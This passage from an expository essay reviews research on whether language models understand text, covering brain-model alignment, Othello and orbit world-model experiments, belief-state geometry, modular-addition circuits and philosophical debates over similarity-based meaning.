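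Several newer results are hard to explain by length and position alone. *High-level visual representations in the human brain* used a language model's vectors for photograph captions to predict brain activity in people looking at the photographs. Vectors for whole captions did better than averages of vectors for the separate words, so the relations between the words mattered. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) found that in models with higher brain scores, the order of the layers also tended to match the time course of brain activity (a correlation of 0.54). Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, reports that the match between models and brain activity depends on the models having learned from human language.

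*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) also found this match in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. The cause of the match is still uncertain. The paper cites recent work suggesting that surprisal, a measure of how unexpected each word is to the model, explains brain scores less well than researchers had assumed.

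Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, tested whether a model's likeness to the brain affects how well it handles language. They trained small models to keep predicting words well while making the models' vectors less useful for predicting brain scans. Control models had the same training, but with the scans in the wrong order. On more than 200 tests of grammar, meaning and other aspects of language, the less brain-like models did worse than the controls overall, though the results for GPT-2 were weak or inconsistent.

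The experiment shows that the lost information was useful for language, but not that models need to arrange information as the brain does. Training that removes whatever predicts brain activity may also remove word meanings that any good reader would need. The tests also used probes, so they don't show how well the models themselves could use the information.

### Which people?

All these comparisons treat human readers as if they shared one representation. In the odd-one-out task, even the best possible predictor would get only about 67% of individual choices right, because people who see the same trio often disagree. *Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of words for common animals and politicians, which estimated that 10 to 30 versions of such concepts exist in the population. Participants wrongly believed that others shared their version.

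Averaging readers' judgments doesn't remove the problem, because the average can match no individual reader's view. If half of readers group penguins with ducks because both are birds, and the other half group them with seals because of where they live, the average puts penguins between ducks and seals.

Xu and colleagues' benchmark suggests a better threshold, the usual similarity between two people. A model would then pass if it were as close to a typical person as other people are. This allows for variation between people, but a model can pass too easily. Suppose each person's ratings are half shared opinion and half personal variation, measured by variance. Two people's ratings will correlate at 0.5, but each person's ratings will correlate with the average of a large crowd at 1/√2, or about 0.71. So a model that has learned the crowd's average will agree with people more than they agree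 with one another. This may be why all four models did so when rating how good or bad a word's meaning is.

The benchmark also gives lower scores to people who differ from most others for good reasons. A river engineer probably groups kinds of riverbank differently from most readers, and so would score lower than a beginner despite knowing more.

Typical people can also be wrong. Oktar and colleagues discuss early astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe and others who put the Sun there. Both groups could predict where the planets would appear, so they would have answered many questions in nearly the same way, though they represented the heavens very differently. If understanding had been judged by similarity to the typical person of that time, anyone who put the Sun at the centre would have seemed to understand the heavens less well. Similarly, Oktar and colleagues cite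 work in which training made models better at classifying things while making their representations less like people's.

In Amouyal and colleagues' experiments, the best model drew fewer wrong conclusions from garden-path sentences than people did. If models are judged by how closely they match the way people read such sentences, this greater accuracy counts against the model.

A defender of the similarity account can answer part of this by pointing out that Moore proposes a human ideal only for language. English speakers can hardly all be wrong about what "bank" means, though they can all be wrong about why rivers flood.

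Even for language, the ideal representation may not include everything in the human one. People who read that Ana fished may think of arms casting a line, and models do worst on such features. A model that underrates the role of arms in fishing can still work out that Ana was beside a river and that the bank flooded. Whether the model has understood the sentence less well depends on whether the arm movement is part of what "fished" means or only something people tend to imagine when they read it.

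## Do models recover the structure behind the text?

Human readers are an awkward standard for judging a model's understanding because they differ and can all be wrong. Some tasks have a standard that doesn't depend on readers. In a board game, the list of moves determines where the pieces are, so researchers can compare a model's vectors with the actual board position. They can also compare the vectors with the conclusions a perfect predictor would draw from the text so far, or with the rule that produces the correct answers. A model that doesn't match such a standard may lack information, rely on a shortcut that fails in unfamiliar cases, or have found a different solution that works just as well.

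### The Othello board

In Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc's colour therefore depends on any later moves that flipped it, so a list of moves doesn't show it directly.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start. The input did not state the rules or that B4 is next to C4. After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy without any games that began with one of the opening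 moves. On games with that opening, its top prediction was illegal 0.02% of the time.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the network's vectors. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time. Probes that were themselves small neural networks were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer. On an untrained network, they were wrong about 26% of the time, so training had made the board much easier to read from the vectors.

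To find out whether the predictions depended on the board, the researchers altered the network's vectors until the probe reported that one disc had changed colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The network made an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal ones it missed. With its vectors left unchanged, it would have averaged 2.68 errors against the same altered boards. Altering the vectors worked equally well for boards that no legal game can reach, which the network can't have memorised.

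Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, explained why the linear probes had failed. The network represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right up to 99.6% of the time, and adding a single direction to the vectors was enough to flip a disc. This coding carries the same information as black and white, since anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one into the other. A researcher who used linear probes to measure how closely the network matched a black-and-white board would have wrongly concluded that it represented the position only roughly.

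From about the middle of the game, the network often identified all the legal moves correctly in an earlier layer than it represented the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that a simpler method may be enough when few squares are empty. But changing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions in late positions, so it seems to use both that representation and the simpler method.

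The network also works out the board differently from a person, who would start from the opening position and apply one flipping rule after each move. To do this, a transformer would need about as many layers as there are moves, and this one has eight. Other researchers traced some of its computations and found many small rules tied to particular squares. One rule is that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to that player. This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the errors. Together, the rules produce an accurate board, even if they could be called shortcuts. There may be no neater method that fits in eight layers.

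### A map with impossible streets

Keyon Vafa and colleagues obtained a less encouraging result with taxi routes in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for rides in New York City, using up to 4.7 billion tokens. Nearly all the turns the models predicted were legal, and the models' vectors seemed to encode where the taxi was. But the street map that the researchers reconstructed from the predictions contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets.

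The models' directions also became much less accurate when streets were closed, though a driver with a correct map could have found another route. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding of the world*, Vafa said that closing just 1% of the streets made accuracy fall from nearly 100% to 67%.

Researchers can detect an incoherent map without closing streets by comparing routes that meet. If two taxis with the same destination reach the same corner by different routes, the same directions are legal for both from then on, so a model that tracks their location correctly should allow the same continuations after both routes. Testing only the next turn can miss an error that shows up several turns later. On a measure of this kind, a model trained on random walks through the city scored 100% when the researchers looked only at the next turn, but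 50% when they took longer continuations into account.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* applied the same tests to two of Li and colleagues' Othello networks. The one trained on random games had recovered the true structure of the game, and it continued to play legally when the researchers replaced its moves with other legal ones. The one trained on championship games failed immediately. Vafa attributes the difference to random players making all the possible moves, including bad ones that champions avoid. The championship network's failure therefore looks like ignorance of unusual positions, though it may simply have had too little data, since it had seen only about 110,000 games.

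The taxi models are better described as having learned a shortcut. Their implied map can't be another valid solution, because it gives wrong directions after a small change to the city.

### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler discovered that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained these ellipses by a force between any two bodies,

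*F* = *G* × *m*₁ × *m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Ellipses are enough for predicting where a planet will be, but Newton's law also applies to problems that have nothing to do with orbits.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits also recovers Newton's law. They trained it on coordinates from 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. They then trained it a little further to output the force on a planet, giving it the true force at 1% of the points on orbits from our own solar system. A model that already represented forces should have needed only a few examples, but the transformer predicted the forces at the remaining points poorly.

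They repeated the experiment with the size of the force in thousands of solar systems, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted the model's answers. For one sample of systems, the program's formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × *m*₁)), which does not depend on distance. Each of the five samples gave a different formula, and all five were wrong. When they instead gave the program answers from a simple predictor that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

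Heavy and light bodies fall alike, so a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, and a model can hardly infer it from the path. Vafa and colleagues therefore included two of the true forces from every test orbit in the training data. Only the distance varied within an orbit, so the model had enough information to work out the remaining forces. The researchers concluded that it relied on separate shortcuts for different sets of data.

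Their method measures what a model readily learns from a few new examples, which may differ from what it uses in its original task. For Othello, they gave positions arbitrary labels and checked whether a network treated different move orders alike when they led to the same board. A transformer trained on Othello did no better than an untrained one (0.70 and 0.71, where 1 is perfect). But when the task was to say which player had more discs, training on Othello raised accuracy from 75% to 96%. The trained network evidently had plenty of information about the board, even though it didn't use the board to generalise arbitrary labels.

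They also trained a network to output the whole board. Even when it got some squares wrong, its board often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The network had recovered "enough of" the board, in their words, to predict the next move. Two boards can allow the same moves now and different ones later, so the missing detail would matter in a task that requires predicting further ahead.

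### Another way to predict an orbit

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the orbit model's failure to its input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. Neighbouring positions therefore started with unrelated embeddings, just as "Bank" and " bank" do in a language model. After training, the best linear fit from embeddings to coordinates still left 14% of the variation unexplained. Without an accurate distance between two bodies, the model can't calculate the force between them.

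Liu and colleagues gave their own models plain numbers instead, and added noise during training so that the models would learn to cope with small errors. They also varied how many past positions a model could use. With only two, the next position *r*ₜ₊₁ is approximately

*r*ₜ₊₁ ≈ 2*r*ₜ − *r*ₜ₋₁ + *a* × (Δ*t*)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at the same speed. The last term, in which *a* is the acceleration due to gravity and Δ*t* is the time between positions, bends the path towards the Sun. A model given two positions needs *a*, which is proportional to the force, to predict the next one accurately.

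Linear probes recovered the force almost perfectly from the models limited to two positions (*R*² = 0.999, where 1 is perfect) but less well from those with 100 (about 0.9). They recovered the dimensions of the ellipse better from the models with 100 positions (0.998) than from those with two (about 0.9). Given a long stretch of the orbit, a model seems to fit an ellipse and continue the curve, as Kepler might have done. The models with 100 positions also made better predictions.

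Fitting an ellipse is therefore another valid way to predict orbits. Liu and colleagues regard it as mere curve-fitting, and speculate that only a model with Newton's law could handle situations very different from its training data. Whether the ellipse counts as understanding depends on what the model is supposed to understand. A model that represents the ellipse has captured something true and general about orbits, but not why planets follow them. Liu and colleagues' simulation was also simpler than the original, because the Sun stayed in one place and had the same mass in every system. A planet's acceleration then depends only on its position, so the model never had to work out any masses.

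A result that looks like the discovery of a law can have a simpler explanation. In *JEPA-Anything* (2026), a model trained on planets' positions and velocities had internal components whose frequencies followed another of Kepler's laws. This law relates how often a planet goes round, *f*, to the size of its orbit, *a*:

*f* ∝ *a*^(−3/2)

The fitted exponent was −1.4991. But real orbits obey this law, so any correct set of planetary frequencies will fit it, whether or not the model used the law to find them.

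Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, tried to improve orbit models by building in some physics. In one experiment, they also trained a model to output each planet's angular momentum, a quantity that stays constant along an orbit. The average squared error of its forecasts fell from 1.08 to 0.14, although the error without this extra training varied enormously between runs. More accurate forecasts don't necessarily obey the laws of physics more closely, however. The model with the lowest error, 0.06, kept angular momentum less steady than several less accurate models did.

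They also repeated a version of the force test with a model that used positions relative to the star and had extra training on how its own vectors change as a planet moves. It learned the direction of the force better than the plain model did, with the average cosine between the predicted and true directions rising from 0.34 to 0.54. A score of 0.54 is still far from 1, and the result comes from a single pretraining run.

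### The beliefs of an ideal predictor

Expecting a model to recover the state of the world is sometimes too demanding, because the text may not reveal it. After "The bank", nobody can know whether the writer means a riverside or a financial institution. A reader can at best keep both meanings in mind and adjust their odds as more words arrive. An ideal predictor's belief state is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible hidden states of the world, given everything it has read. "Belief" here means only these probabilities.

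Suppose someone has picked one of two coins, with equal chances, and is tossing it repeatedly. One coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other 50%. After one head, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is the biased coin:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.70 = 0.64

After a second head, the probability is 0.405 / 0.530, or 0.76. If *b* is this probability, the chance that the next toss is a head is 0.5 + 0.4*b*.

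| Tosses so far | Probability of the biased coin | Probability that the next toss is a head |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Head | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Head, head | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Head, tail | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| Tail, head | 0.26 | 0.61 |

If a model stayed at 0.50 after two heads, it would not be using the tosses as evidence about the coin. If it always predicted the share of heads so far, it would be using a shortcut that is very inaccurate after a few tosses and nearly right after thousands. Storing only the numbers of heads and tails would be another valid solution, because the two counts determine the belief exactly. Each head multiplies the odds that the coin is biased by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each tail multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

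In this example, one could also recover the belief from the prediction for the next toss, but that isn't always possible. For example, one machine might toss a fair coin every time, while another tosses it once and then repeats the result forever. Before the first toss, the probability of heads is 0.5 for both machines, but a predictor that will have to forecast the second toss needs to keep track of which machine is more likely.

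*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) looked for belief states in small transformers. The training sequences came from a simple random process with three hidden states and three possible tokens. An ideal predictor's belief about the current hidden state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each new token moves the point, and the points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

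The transformer received only the tokens. Shai and colleagues recorded its residual stream vectors after many sequences and fitted a linear map from them to the triangle. The mapped vectors reproduced the fractal, and the pattern became clearer during training. The distances between the model's vectors along the relevant directions therefore reflected how much an ideal predictor's beliefs would differ between sequences.

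They also used a process in which different beliefs can give the same probabilities for the next token. For this process, they found the full pattern only by combining vectors from several layers. This makes sense because the last layer needs only the next-token probabilities, so differences between beliefs that affect only later tokens can disappear there. The earlier layers had kept information about those later tokens, even though the model was trained only to predict the next one. But the linear maps are probes, so they don't establish that the predictions depended on these directions.

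Researchers can't run the same test on ordinary text, because nobody knows the process that produces it or what an ideal predictor would believe. They can test the narrower claim that large models' behaviour changes as if they were updating beliefs. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) treats examples in a prompt as evidence, and steering a model's activations as a change to its prior odds. This simple Bayesian account predicted well how the two together affect language models' answers.

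In individual cases, large models also seem to represent a hidden cause of the text. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that answered English prompts in Russian had internally represented the writer as a native Russian speaker. An ideal predictor of its faulty training data might have represented the writer the same way, because prompts like these had Russian replies in that data. Even an ideal predictor can therefore be wrong about the world if the data it has to predict is misleading.

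### Adding on a clock face

Researchers can also compare a model with the correct rule. One such rule is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Five hours after 9 o'clock it is 2 o'clock, because a clock starts again after 12. Researchers have worked out in detail how small networks learn this rule.

Such networks often show grokking, a late switch from memorising examples to applying a general rule. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all of those correctly, but only much later began to answer the others correctly.

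The network had learned to turn numbers into angles. On an ordinary clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Together they make 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them with the standard formulas:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

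For 9 and 5, the first formula gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, the cosine of 60°. The second gives 0.87, the sine of 60°.

The network scores each candidate answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. On one clock, the correct answer, 2, gets a score of 1, but its neighbours, 1 and 3, each get 0.87, which leaves only a small margin. The network therefore adds up the scores from several clocks that turn at different speeds. A second clock might turn 150° per hour.

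| Candidate answer to 9 + 5 | Score at 30° per hour | Score at 150° per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 12 or 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 8 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

The correct answer's lead over the next-best answer has grown from 0.13 to 1. The network with 113 hours used five such clocks.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues could also follow the rule as it developed. It formed gradually, but the memorised answers interfered with it, so the network still got most new pairs wrong. Training penalised large weights, which eventually removed the memorised answers because they needed larger weights than the rule. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only after that. For a while, the network contained much of the correct rule but couldn't use it reliably, so a test of its answers would have missed the rule.

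Early in training, the network relies on memorised sums. Later, it can add correctly without using the clock method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that small changes to a network's design or starting weights could lead it to a second method, which uses the midpoint between the two numbers on the clock face. The midpoint between 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7 o'clock, and twice 7 is 14, or 2 o'clock. The opposite direction, 1 o'clock, gives the same answer because twice 1 is also 2, so the network treats opposite slices of the circle alike. This method has trouble with opposite numbers such as 3 and 9, whose midpoint is at the centre and has no direction. Using several circles solves most of this problem.

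Both methods match the ideal if it is just the rule, which gives the correct answer for every pair. If the ideal is the clock method, the second network falls short even though it gives the same answers. Anyone using the similarity account has to decide how much detail about the method belongs in the ideal, and it is hard to see why either method would be the better way to understand addition.

### From small tasks to large models

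These experiments show that learning to predict the next token can lead a network to represent a board, an ideal predictor's beliefs or a general rule. The taxi models show that nearly perfect predictions don't guarantee such a representation. Neither result shows what a large language model does with a particular text.

Large language models differ from these networks in ways that could make it easier or harder to recover structure. The Othello network learned only from moves, while a large model's training text includes the rules of Othello, commentaries on games and books about strategy. A large model can also write out the board after each move before it answers, which avoids the limit imposed by its number of layers. But the Othello network had 20 million games from which to learn a single small world. A large model has to divide its capacity among a wide range of subjects, many of which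 its training text covers thinly.

Vafa and colleagues tested three large models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the force at 10 of them, then asked for the remaining values without saying that these were forces. Most of the answers were poor, and the formulas that fitted the answers were not Newton's law. All three models could have stated that law if asked, so they failed either to recognise that it applied or to carry out the calculation. This differs from the failure of the orbit model, which had never been shown the law. The test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have since replaced all three, so it is weak evidence about current models.

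Arithmetic is the best case for a direct comparison, because researchers have looked inside both small and large models. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a helix, a circle stretched out along a line, and add them with a version of the clock method. Other research, which Vafa and colleagues cite, found that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" instead of one coherent procedure. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it combined a rough estimate with a memorised fact about last digits. The small network's circuit therefore also appears in larger models, but alongside other methods. The small network, which used that circuit alone, had been trained only on addition.

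Unlike an Othello board, the scene behind a sentence can't be specified completely. The sentence about Ana fishing from the bank leaves most of the scene open. Researchers can still use probes and interventions to check whether a model represents the parts that the sentence does settle, such as where she was and what flooded. A positive result would show that the model had recovered those parts of the scene, which is a much weaker claim than saying it has a model of the world.

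## Does similar structure guarantee the same meaning?

Researchers who compare networks by the distances between their vectors rely on an idea that philosophers debated in the 1990s. Paul Churchland proposed that a concept is a position in a network's space of possible states, and that two people's concepts are alike if their positions are similar. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore replied that no theory of meaning could work this way. If they were right, a model's state could closely resemble the ideal one and still have a different meaning.

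### "Nixon is dead"

Churchland illustrated his proposal with faces. Each face is a point in a space whose dimensions are features such as nose width, and faces that look alike are close together. His drawing has three dimensions, though he thought people probably use at least twenty. If concepts work like this, two people can share a concept well enough without anyone having to say when two meanings are exactly the same, which philosophers have found very hard to do.

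In *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, Fodor and Lepore (1999) argue that a theory of meaning needs sameness, not just similarity. "Nixon is dead" is true exactly when Nixon is dead. If "is dead" stood for a range of properties similar to being dead, that range could include lying in a coma on one's deathbed, and the sentence could be true while Nixon was still alive. Weakening "true" to "roughly true" doesn't help, because dogs have a lot in common with cats, yet "Dogs are cats" isn't even roughly true.

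They raise a related problem about composition, the way the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its words. A word has to contribute the same meaning to every sentence it appears in, and similarity is too loose for this. "Cat" is similar in meaning to "leopard" in "the leopard is on the mat", because both are felines. "Leopard" is similar to "explosion" in "the explosion caused a lot of damage", because both are dangerous. But nothing in the sentence about the explosion is similar in meaning to "cat".

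Both arguments depend on the fact that any two things are similar in some respect, and that it can matter a great deal which respect that is. For example, a landscape with a tiger in it may look almost exactly like one without.

Moore's version of the similarity account partly avoids the argument about truth, because the ideal representation can be exact. It can represent Nixon as dead, and a reader whose state is only close to it has understood imperfectly. But the problem returns when the account sets a threshold for how close a reader's state must be to count as understanding. A reader who thinks Nixon is in a coma is right about the man and right that his condition is grave, so they might meet the threshold despite being wrong about the one thing the sentence asserts.

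The argument about composition is weaker when similarity is a fixed measure. Fodor and Lepore get from cats to explosions by changing the respect in which things are similar halfway, from being feline to being dangerous. A measure such as the cosine doesn't allow this. If two vectors each have a cosine of 0.9 with a third, the cosine between them can't be lower than 0.62, though small differences can still add up over a long chain.

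### Whose dimensions?

Even with a fixed measure, we still have to choose the dimensions. If Churchland had replaced the width of the nose with the weight of the face's owner, neighbouring faces would no longer have looked alike. Fodor and Lepore also point out that different people's concepts may not have the same dimensions. Suppose you think Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and I have never heard of Guadalajara. Your concept of Nebraska then has a position on a dimension that mine lacks, and Churchland's theory doesn't determine how similar our concepts are.

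Laakso and Cottrell proposed getting around the mismatch by comparing the distances among one network's states with the distances among the other's. They found that networks with different input codes and different numbers of units arranged the same inputs in similar ways. Churchland considered this a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore. *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* traces RSA back to this method.

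Fodor and Lepore replied that Churchland had confused two kinds of space. Each dimension of a neural space is the activity of one neuron, while each dimension of a semantic space is a property, such as hardness. Laakso and Cottrell had shown how to compare networks with different numbers of neurons, but it doesn't follow that matching states have the same content. Suppose two people agree about how hard, heavy and dark rocks are, but one of them also thinks that rocks are more animate than turtles. Their concepts of a rock match on three dimensions, but we would hesitate to call the concepts similar.

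The rocks example is a weaker objection to Laakso and Cottrell's method than to Churchland's original proposal. Someone who thinks that rocks are animate will probably put them closer to turtles, so comparing distances would reveal the disagreement if turtles were among the inputs. *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* describes a harder case. One person represents a dog as small in size and medium in speed, and another represents it as small in usefulness and medium in furriness. Both put the dog in the same position, but they are thinking about different properties. If size happened to vary with usefulness, and speed with furriness, across everything being compared, the distances would match too.

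### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a more general problem, in response to Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. Suppose someone tells us that three things stand in some relation with the same structure as three stations on a one-way railway, where the first leads to the second and the second to the third. This is true of any three things, because we can always define a relation that fits. For a spoon, a cat and a cloud, we can define one that holds from the spoon to the cat, from the cat to the cloud, and in no other case.

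The same method works for every structure. Three objects form nine ordered pairs, counting pairs of an object with itself. A relation is any selection of these pairs, so there are 2⁹ = 512 relations among three objects, including every pattern that three objects can have. Learning that some relation has a given pattern therefore tells us only that there are enough objects to form it.

For the same reason, a model's vectors for a thousand cities match the cities under one relation and a thousand grains of sand under another. Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, concludes that such correspondences are so common that they can't by themselves make anything a representation. If they were enough, any structure would count as a representation, and there would be no fact about what it represented.

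### Matching any algorithm to any network

Newman's problem has a modern counterpart in causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. For example, the text "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". One simple algorithm for such texts checks whether the giver was introduced first or second, stores the result in a single variable, and names the other person.

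To test whether a network uses this algorithm, researchers look for the variable in its vectors. They learn a map that converts a vector into new coordinates and reserve some of them for the variable. They then replace the reserved coordinates with those from another text, in which the first person is the giver. Finally, they convert the result back into an ordinary vector and let the network finish. If the reserved coordinates hold the variable, the network should now answer "Kristi". The score is the share of such swaps that produce the answer the algorithm predicts.

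Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test is uninformative if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. Under certain assumptions, every algorithm that solves a task then matches every network that solves it. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different vectors in every layer, and that every layer has some vector that leads to each possible answer. Language models seem to meet the first, since Nikolaou and colleagues proved something very similar. The proof works roughly because a powerful enough map can work out the whole input from the vector, run the algorithm itself, and return a vector that produces the required answer. A match therefore doesn't show that the network runs the algorithm.

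Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on small language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. With a complicated map, the swaps succeeded 100% of the time in models with random weights, which can't do the task. When the map could only rotate or reflect the vectors, the success rate rose as the largest model learned the task and came close to 100% only at the end of training.

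In a further experiment, however, the complicated maps scored low when Sutter and colleagues tested them on names that had not appeared in the maps' training examples. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn one from a limited set of examples and have it work on new ones.

### Ruling out trivial matches

One remedy is to limit the map's complexity. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps for features that researchers have reason to think are linear. In other cases, they see no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. Even their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, a sign that the map had learned part of the task. It helps to test the map on new material and to run the same procedure on an untrained network.

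Some earlier experiments on Claude are much less exposed to this problem. Lindsey and colleagues found the Texas features by training a substitute to reproduce the model's computations. Nobody trained those features to make "Austin" change to "Sacramento", so the swap's success is real evidence.

Another remedy is to say in advance which relations count. *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023) points out that Newman's objection works only against the claim that some relation exists. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, makes a similar reply. Researchers who compare a model's vectors with the world use the cosine between vectors, and they can't switch to a new relation if the result is disappointing. Williams describes a 2021 study that compared three language models' vectors for colour words with a standard map of how people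 perceive colours. Words for similar colours tended to have similar vectors. The match was modest but statistically significant, and the study could easily have found no match.

If the relation is fixed in advance, a match is unlikely to be a coincidence, but Williams describes another possibility. A model's vectors may match one structure only because it resembles a second structure that explains the model's behaviour more directly. For example, people use the words for similar colours in similar sentences, so the vectors might match the colours only because they match the way people write about colours.

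Many philosophers respond by requiring that the system use the correspondence. In the version Williams adopts, this use must explain why the system succeeds at a task. His main example is the rat's hippocampus, a brain region with cells that respond to particular places. Cells for neighbouring places have strong connections, so the pattern of connections mirrors the layout of the rat's surroundings. Several models of route planning propose that the brain uses this pattern to find the shortest path to a goal. If they are correct, a rat whose connections matched its surroundings less well would get lost more often. The rat's ability to find its way does not depend on whether its cells also match some grains of sand.

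Mamak and Miłkowski (2025) argue in *Meaning from matching* that to represent something, a system must also be able to evaluate its information for errors, for example by checking several sources against one another. A mismatch then affects the system itself, rather than being visible only to a researcher who compares the system with the world.

### The network that saw one pixel

Matching structure can mislead even when researchers use a standard measure and compare a network with a real brain. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues demonstrated this in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2022), using networks that sort photographs into ten categories, such as dogs and ships. They trained one network on ordinary photographs and a second on photographs with one pixel altered in each, at a position that depended on the category. If the first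 network's vectors for two categories were close together, the altered pixels for those categories were also close together.

The second network learned to rely only on the pixel. It sorted photographs perfectly with the pixel and little better than chance without it. Yet on photographs with the pixel, its RSA score with the first network was about as high as the score between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower when the positions of the pixels were unrelated to the first network's distances.

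Dujmović and colleagues then did the same with recordings from the visual cortex of macaques, using a small patch in place of the pixel. Networks that relied on the patch matched the monkeys' brain activity as closely as networks trained on ordinary photographs did.

In their last experiment, Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels without using brain data, which addresses the objection that such an arrangement would never occur by accident. They put the pixels for living things near one another, and within that group they put the pixels for faces near one another, and so on. The resulting networks matched human brain activity as well as ordinary networks did. Real categories are nested in this way, so many properties of real photographs could have a similar effect. The researchers don't claim that this explains any particular published result.

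A defender of Churchland could insist that the pattern of distances is the representation, so the pixel network does represent dogs and ships as the ordinary network does. But restoring one pixel in each photograph removes the similarity between the two networks' patterns, and the ordinary network performs equally well either way. The defender would therefore have to say which photographs determine whether the two representations are the same.

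The experiment is a practical example of Fodor and Lepore's complaint about respects. The two networks place the same categories close together, but on the basis of different properties. To find out which property a network responds to, a researcher has to change one property while keeping the others fixed.

### Nearly the same answers

The pixel network had the right structure for the wrong reasons. Conversely, two models can give nearly the same answers but have very different structures. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025), Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues studied this as a question of identifiability, or how far a model's outputs determine what is inside it.

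These results apply to models that compute probabilities from the dot product of an input's vector with each possible answer's vector, as language models do in their last step. Earlier work had shown that if two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, an invertible linear map turns one model's last-layer vectors into the other's. This holds as long as the vectors spread out in every dimension of the space.

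Nielsen and colleagues prove that the conclusion fails when the probabilities are only nearly the same. For example, a model's answer vectors could be arrows of equal length pointing outwards from the centre of a circle, with each input's vector pointing close to the arrow for its correct answer. A second model could have the same arrows in a different order, with its inputs moved to match. When the arrows are long, nearly all the probability goes to the answer closest to the input, so the two models give nearly the same probabilities even though they place different answers next to each other.

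The table gives some of their measurements. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the difference between the models' probabilities, and is 0 when the probabilities are identical. The correlation measures the similarity of the vectors, and would be 1 if a linear map related them perfectly.

| Length of the arrows | Difference in probabilities | Similarity of the vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
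| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The models' answers become almost identical, while their vectors remain as different as before. One model might put "river" next to "lake" and another might put it next to "invoice", though both assign a probability close to 1 to Ana being beside a river.

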